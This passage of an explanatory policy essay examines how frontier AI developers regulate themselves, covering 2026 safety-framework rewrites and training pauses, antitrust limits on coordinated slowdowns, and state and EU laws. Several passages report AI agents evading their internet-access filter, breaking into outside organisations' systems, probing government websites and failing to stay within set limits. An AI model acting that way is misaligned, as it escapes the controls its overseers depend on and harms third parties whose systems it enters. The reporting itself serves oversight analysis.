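In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out four conditions for doing so. The company must first rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

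The argument for such a clause is reasonable. Strict safeguards on one model protect the public less once criminals can get the same help from another, and they still inconvenience honest users. A public announcement would also alert governments to the rival's conduct.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would count only the risk its model adds to what the rival has already created. Suppose one poorly protected model raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack from 1% to 5%. A second such model might raise it only to 5.5%, since an attacker needs just one. OpenAI could call that half a percentage point insignificant, even though its model would have added four points if released first. The next developer could then make the same argument.

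*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the 2025 framework "isn't much of a commitment". It notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond if a model reached "critical", the highest danger grade. The question became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its next flagship model, Astra, might have reached that grade in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began to rewrite the framework again.

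This time OpenAI announced stricter requirements, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards. But like Anthropic, it was changing its rules as its models approached the limits they set. A company that decides both what counts as critical and which safeguards are adequate can usually find a way to continue without openly breaking a promise to stop, such as the one in OpenAI's 2023 framework.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

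The Future of Life Institute noted in its July index that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Within weeks, both companies had stopped some of their own work without waiting for others.

After the Hugging Face attack and its assessment of Astra, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also stopped much of its research on Astra and on hacking until it could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*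 that staff would have to wait as long as that took.

The wait for the largest run ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The new monitoring may be a greater burden than the wait. Constantin puts its computing overhead at about 20%, which will continue for as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to improve its models.

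After the discovery that its models had entered three organisations' systems, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of the riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day. The halt may have slowed later models, but it did not prevent this release.

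OpenAI began a second, broader pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past the filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. AP instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

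Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but that does not by itself stop the company from using the model internally.

OpenAI was still citing its pause as evidence of restraint on 30 November. Its statement that day described the decision as harmful to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The company cited this harm in arguing for rules that would apply to every developer. A figure for the delay or lost revenue would let outsiders judge how much it had sacrificed.

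There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's first pause was in the news. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it restricted access at first. Meta did delay a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Anthropic paused its releases in November, more than a month after OpenAI's second pause, and gave its own reasons. Release dates are imperfect evidence, since a company may have finished most of the work on a model months earlier, but none of these companies is known to have waited because OpenAI did.

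The pauses show that developers will sometimes accept a loss without any legal order. But each company had just discovered that its agents were breaking into other people's computers, or might soon become much better at it. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, criminal inquiries and lost customers. In the terms of the two-lab game, the incidents had made rushing riskier for these companies in particular, so they had reason to slow down even if nobody else did. Companies might not show the same restraint if a danger fell entirely on strangers or had not yet caused an embarrassing accident.

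The Future of Life Institute also describes a government-ordered halt. In June, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 a few days after its public release. The department later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. A company can end its own pause whenever it considers its safeguards good enough, but it needs the government's agreement to end a halt like this one.

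### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also kept a limit that cost it business. In 2026 the US defence department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. Unlike a pause, this limit had no end date after which the company could expect to recover the sale.

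The refusal alone could not keep AI out of these uses. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints", and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all reversed earlier bans on military use, though Anthropic kept its two specific limits.

Those limits are also narrower than they may sound. After a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise without knowing what its model had done.

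### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries have longer records of self-regulation. In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The main association of American chemical producers later adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and the safe handling of chemicals. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

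King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used official records of toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Companies with higher emissions were more likely to join. Members did not then improve faster than the rest of the industry, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly.

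*Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a different method and reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. One explanation for both results is that shared membership protects the worst companies, because the public sees the whole industry as responsible and cannot tell which members follow the codes. The industry later introduced outside certification.

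The comparison with AI is imperfect, because regulators had data on each plant's emissions and no equivalent data exist for the danger an AI model poses. The early signatories of the White House commitments also scored better than the later ones, whereas Responsible Care attracted companies with poor records. The Seoul commitments look more like Responsible Care, since a company such as Mistral could sign them, publish no framework and remain on the list.

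After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers whose businesses it endangers. The grades can also affect insurance costs.

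In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) argues that this pressure worked because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. But he also shows that it failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the institute criticised the management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. The institute then pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top management, and the senior executives left the following year.

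The inspectors already knew that Peach Bottom was badly run, but the owner made the necessary changes only after the regulator closed the plant. Private inspection was still valuable, because the institute's staff knew more about daily operations than the government did and could advise on problems that operators might have hidden from a regulator. The embedded evaluators at AI companies could play a similar role. At present, an evaluator whose warning is ignored can publish it, within the limits of its contract, but no American regulator has standing power to shut down a frontier developer's operations as the commission can close a reactor.

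Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor.

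## Agreements among developers and the limits of competition law

AI developers could try to use contracts to protect one another from losing customers when they slow down. Each would promise to slow down under stated conditions, let an outsider check that it had done so, and pay a penalty if it cheated. In the two-lab game, signing such an agreement carried no risk, because it took effect only if both labs signed. But American competition law (antitrust law) forbids many agreements between rivals to produce less, even when the companies have good reasons for them.

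### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned with its developer's intentions, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He believes today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

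Amodei's first step is to put embedded evaluators inside every frontier developer, and Anthropic unilaterally promised to accept them. Later agreements would depend on these evaluators, since a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can report a broken promise but has no power to punish the company for it.

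In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that developers could limit the computation used in training, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. The guide also describes checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met particular alignment standards before developing it further or releasing it. Unlike a cap on computation, which could slow every developer however good its safeguards, a checkpoint holds back only the models that reach it.

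Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote to the essay mentions government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". But he prefers regulation of all American frontier companies, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

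The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, above all China's. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

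Altman, Hassabis and Musk posted their agreement within hours, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which does not limit OpenAI's speed, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. A company needs neither for work it does alone, but the second step requires companies to act together.

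### Why a pact to slow down resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. A court needs to establish only that the companies made such an agreement, and does not consider their reasons. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Whether a court applies the *per se* rule or the rule of reason often decides the case.

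Competitors restrict output when they agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell. A contract among developers to stop training or releasing models would do this explicitly. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college sports, that courts ordinarily condemn such limits because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

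The courts' suspicion makes sense in terms of the two-lab game. Companies that want to raise prices together face the same problem as labs that want to be careful together: all would be better off if everyone held back, but each is tempted to cheat. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies from solving this problem, because customers gain when companies compete. Under a safety pact, customers would also wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Most of the benefit would go to strangers protected from an accident, and a court applying the *per se* rule would not consider that benefit.

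Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that judges may decline to apply the *per se* rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without cooperation, as with a sports league, which needs common rules. Developers could plausibly claim that a safety pause is new to the courts, but it would be harder to claim that AI cannot exist without a pact, since they already sell it without one.

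An agreement's legal risk also depends on its wording. Holland & Knight contrasts companies that agree to slow development collectively with companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second agreement is much safer legally, but it does not slow the race between developers.

### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended a rule in its code of ethics that barred members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

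When Congress passed the Sherman Act, it had already decided that competition generally produces better results. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, and the engineers could not ask a judge to find that competition was bad for their industry. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they told a court that competition was making them careless.

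The precedent may not settle the matter. Felstead suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause more favorably because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never dealt with the companies. Developers could also argue that some joint safety work helps competition. A common test, for example, would let customers compare the safety of different models. This argument is stronger for shared testing than for a shared slowdown, which mainly takes products off the market.

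A company's lawyers have to consider who might sue over an agreement with other developers, as well as who would win. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue even if both federal agencies approve of the agreement. So can private plaintiffs, such as customers harmed by an illegal slowdown, who may recover three times their losses. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court is enough to discourage cooperation that a judge might eventually allow.

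### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed form of agreement in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and withholds related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
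4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose Lab A finds that its new model can break into hospital computers without help. If A stops alone, Lab B may release a similar model a month later. Under the scheme, B stops as well, so A loses less by admitting the problem. But B has to stop because of a test on A's model, and it may suspect that the model failed because A was careless, or that A is glad to see a faster rival delayed. The scheme would therefore need tests that both labs trusted and a clear rule for deciding which models were similar.

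Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. The table lists them from lowest to highest legal risk.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because the developers have agreed nothing |
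| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Significant, though the developers could argue for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could treat it as illegal *per se* |

The mutual auditor is meant to avoid a direct contract between rivals. Each developer hires the same outside body and promises that body, rather than the other developers, to pause if any developer's model fails. An independent auditor using fixed tests would have less room to favour one company, which would help the developers in court. But Felstead observes that one company's failure would still reduce another's output, so a judge could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

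OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output. He adds that the charter's conditions are so vague that the promise may never take effect.

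Matching announcements carry less risk, because courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation of section 1. Altman could copy Amodei's pledge on evaluators without making a contract with him. Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same is riskier. Anthropic made the offer alone, but if the rivals accepted it and arranged to inspect one another, a court might conclude that they had made an agreement.

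Felstead's most important point is that the features that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that it broke competition law. Developers trust a pact more if it has written conditions, a duty to report failed tests, inspections and a penalty for cheating. A plaintiff could use each of these to show that the companies had agreed to restrict output. If the court then struck down the pact, a developer that had relied on the penalty clause probably couldn't collect. Companies could reduce the legal risk by keeping the arrangement loose and informal, but then each would have less reason to believe that the others would stop.

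A legal duty removes this conflict. If Congress required every developer to stop when a model crossed a threshold, inspectors could record everything, and companies could comply without making agreements with one another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests beginning with a temporary government-mandated pause, which officials could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models rather than improve them. Felstead, writing in June 2026, called a statute the cleanest solution but thought it the least likely in the near term.

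### Guidance or an exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC could make cooperation less risky by explaining what they would allow. They last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, and these stopped representing their joint position in 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were updating the guidelines.

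The companies had also approached members of Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as a narrow waiver for work on safety measures. Such a waiver could let companies share safety tests without letting them limit how fast they improve their models. Legislators, regulators and smaller technology firms feared that even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

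Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both statements and says that the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption.

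Woodward alluded to the two agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. In it, the agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, without antitrust trouble. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn one another about a flaw in their models or a new method of misuse. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the speed of development would be much riskier.

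Developers already do some of the joint work that carries less legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to share information. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

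A group of developers with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. A favorable letter would reassure developers about federal prosecutors, and judges might find its reasoning persuasive, but neither a letter nor guidance would prevent a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, put the question to its panel of antitrust experts in November. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of those who replied opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition. Another thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, and that the agencies lacked the expertise to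 do so. A third concluded that the government should regulate AI directly. The Chamber does not name the respondents or say how many there were, so the replies are useful mainly for their arguments.

Guidance could therefore settle doubts about shared tests, warnings and technical standards, which are probably lawful already. It would help much less with an agreement to slow down, which carries the greatest legal risk and most requires developers to rely on one another.

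### What the companies have signed

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, company co-founders and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Critics called it naive about China, an attempt at regulatory capture, or a display of virtue. They also asked why the industry needed the government to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

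One reason is that each company could stop only its own work. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, so the signatories could jointly ask for a slowdown that their employers might not be able to arrange by contract. But signing the statement did not require anyone to slow down.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, the companies did promise to carry out the accord's controls and audits whether or not a law required them. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Brockman signed for OpenAI, and chief executives signed for the other five companies.

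The accord largely avoids the antitrust problem because it does not restrict output. Each company can release a model whenever it likes and need not pause when a rival's model fails a test. This makes the accord fairly safe to sign, but it also means the accord does nothing to stop the race.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could produce the common tests that the accord lacks, but they could also create legal trouble if participants discussed release dates. Trump's signature would not necessarily protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to support petrol prices by showing that federal officials had tacitly approved it.

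The accord is not legally binding, but the administration has turned parts of it into tasks with deadlines. The 3 December meeting set the dates for hiring auditors and for board reviews. The companies also agreed there to form their internal teams by the end of December, according to CNA. By the same date they are to announce how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from entering other systems unexpectedly. They also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

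By early December, the accord had produced a timetable, but none of these deadlines had passed. Evaluators were already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies had promised this before they signed the accord. A separate group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February, 120 days after Trump announced the group.

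### An industry regulator with compulsory membership

Congress could give such meetings legal force. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own binding rules under a government agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must join FINRA to trade securities. It can fine or expel its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises its rules.

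Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds for computation, revenue or research spending to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum could serve as that body. Each developer would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors, and members' fees would pay for its staff. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private group.

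Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a danger threshold in a test of biological knowledge. Its developer would have to submit the results of further tests before release, and the body could block the model if the results were inadequate. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine. The agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

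The body could update a test immediately and let the agency reverse the change later, as FINRA does with minor rules. It could also pay market wages and borrow safety researchers from its members, which would give it more technical knowledge than most government offices have. Members could agree on binding standards without breaking antitrust law, because Congress would have authorised them. Thomas's list of possible rules includes minimum testing periods, which would slow every member's releases together.

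The most serious weakness is that the companies would help write the rules that govern them. An AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence, so two or three could dominate it. Thomas answers that a small industry is also easier for the agency and the public to watch, and that the cost of complying would hardly keep newcomers out when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train. Ferguson's complaint about regulation combined with an antitrust exemption would still apply. A strong agency and a majority of independent directors would reduce the danger, but greater government control would make the body more like an ordinary regulator.

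The plan also depends on Congress to make membership compulsory, which is its most useful feature. Thomas notes that xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. The existing members could improve their standards without legislation, but only a law could make xAI join.

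## What existing laws require and what they have changed

Frontier developers already face binding laws from the European Union and American states, though only Congress could make every American developer join an industry regulator. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Under these laws, each developer writes its own plan for handling the gravest dangers of its models and must carry it out. None of the laws limits the speed of development or requires a licence.

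### A plan the company writes and the state enforces

The design is spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in addition to the three state laws. The main argument for the design is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for this reason.

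Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a stricter version, called enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, a company writes rules to suit its own business and submits them to a regulator, which can send them back if they are too lax. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules, and the regulator checks that the staff are independent and doing their job. If the company breaks a rule it wrote, the state can punish it as if it had broken a public law.

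A regulator can tell a factory which filter to install, limit the pollution that leaves its chimney, or require it to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer recommend the third option where companies differ widely and the regulator cannot easily measure the result. In food safety, one of their examples, a processor identifies the stages at which its food could become contaminated and monitors them.

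Frontier AI meets both conditions. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and each developer has its own models, tests and security systems.

The law's weakness is that a company can write itself an easy plan. Suppose Lab A promises to test its models for hacking ability every two months and to stop training if a test goes badly. Lab B promises only to take test results into account. If both labs test once a year and keep training even after a bad result, A has broken its plan and can be fined, while B has probably kept to its own. Penalising the lab that promised more gives every lab a reason to promise less. In Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the regulator could reject B's plan at the start. California has no approval step, so B's plan takes effect as soon as B publishes it.

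Compulsory plans have still worked in at least one industry. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that required plants to plan how to prevent pollution. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases more than the others did. King and Lenox found a worse result for the voluntary Responsible Care programme, although the two studies covered different plants and used different methods. A state regulating AI will have no emissions records to go by, so it will find it harder to tell a good plan from a poor one.

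### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties also depend on annual revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's.

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, when it brings in outside evaluators and how it protects model weights from theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. California's statute does not set the danger thresholds or specify the safeguards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the state chose to require disclosure rather than restrict what models can do.

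New York and Illinois followed the same pattern, with some additions.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same revenue test | Same revenue test |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report publicly on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, report publicly on new models | Publish and follow a framework, report publicly on new models |
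| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Required |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or possibly $3 million for a repeat | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

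Law firms disagree about New York's penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois penalties, which have a higher limit for repeat violations, mirror New York's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's cap as $1 million per violation.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the text closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents as one of the remaining differences between the two laws.

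Illinois made the largest addition with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, as does the duty to publish a framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so the law may change little in its first year.

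The auditor must know frontier AI safety and have no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A firm such as Accenture, which both evaluates and helps sell Anthropic's models, might not qualify. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, and then post a summary and a redacted report.

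The audit partly addresses the worry about broken promises, since someone outside the company will check whether it kept its written commitments. It does much less about promises that are easy to keep. An auditor who finds that Lab B took its test results into account would have to report that B complied.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer subject to the main duties. If the state caught one breach in four, a single $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $250,000 to the company. Releasing a model two months before a rival could be worth far more. An attorney general might find several violations in one case, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the fine alone will not change companies' incentives to race.

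### Europe's rules and the companies that refused the code

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI must therefore obey it to sell their models there. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* explains.

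Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a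 turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which is large enough to matter in the race. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

The Act sets these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model that carries systemic risk. The regulator can question what the company has written, so the European system is closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme than SB 53 is. The public sees less, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where this would help to assess or reduce a risk.

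Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, and argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has every duty the Act imposes. A signatory can follow the code to show that it complies, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Meta has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. A voluntary code with no law behind it would have left both companies free to do less than their rivals.

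Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only with the developers' agreement.

### A dispute over OpenAI's own words

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had monitored the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that the company had not put them in place.

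OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. The attorney general's office declined to comment, and no enforcement action over the release is publicly known.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce rules that a company has written for itself. OpenAI had written the rule, assessed the model and decided which safeguards the rule required. A court could still reject OpenAI's interpretation, but a prosecutor would first have to prove what an unclear sentence meant, and then that OpenAI had violated it. OpenAI could avoid another such dispute by making its commitment either clearer or weaker.

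### An attack that may not count as an incident

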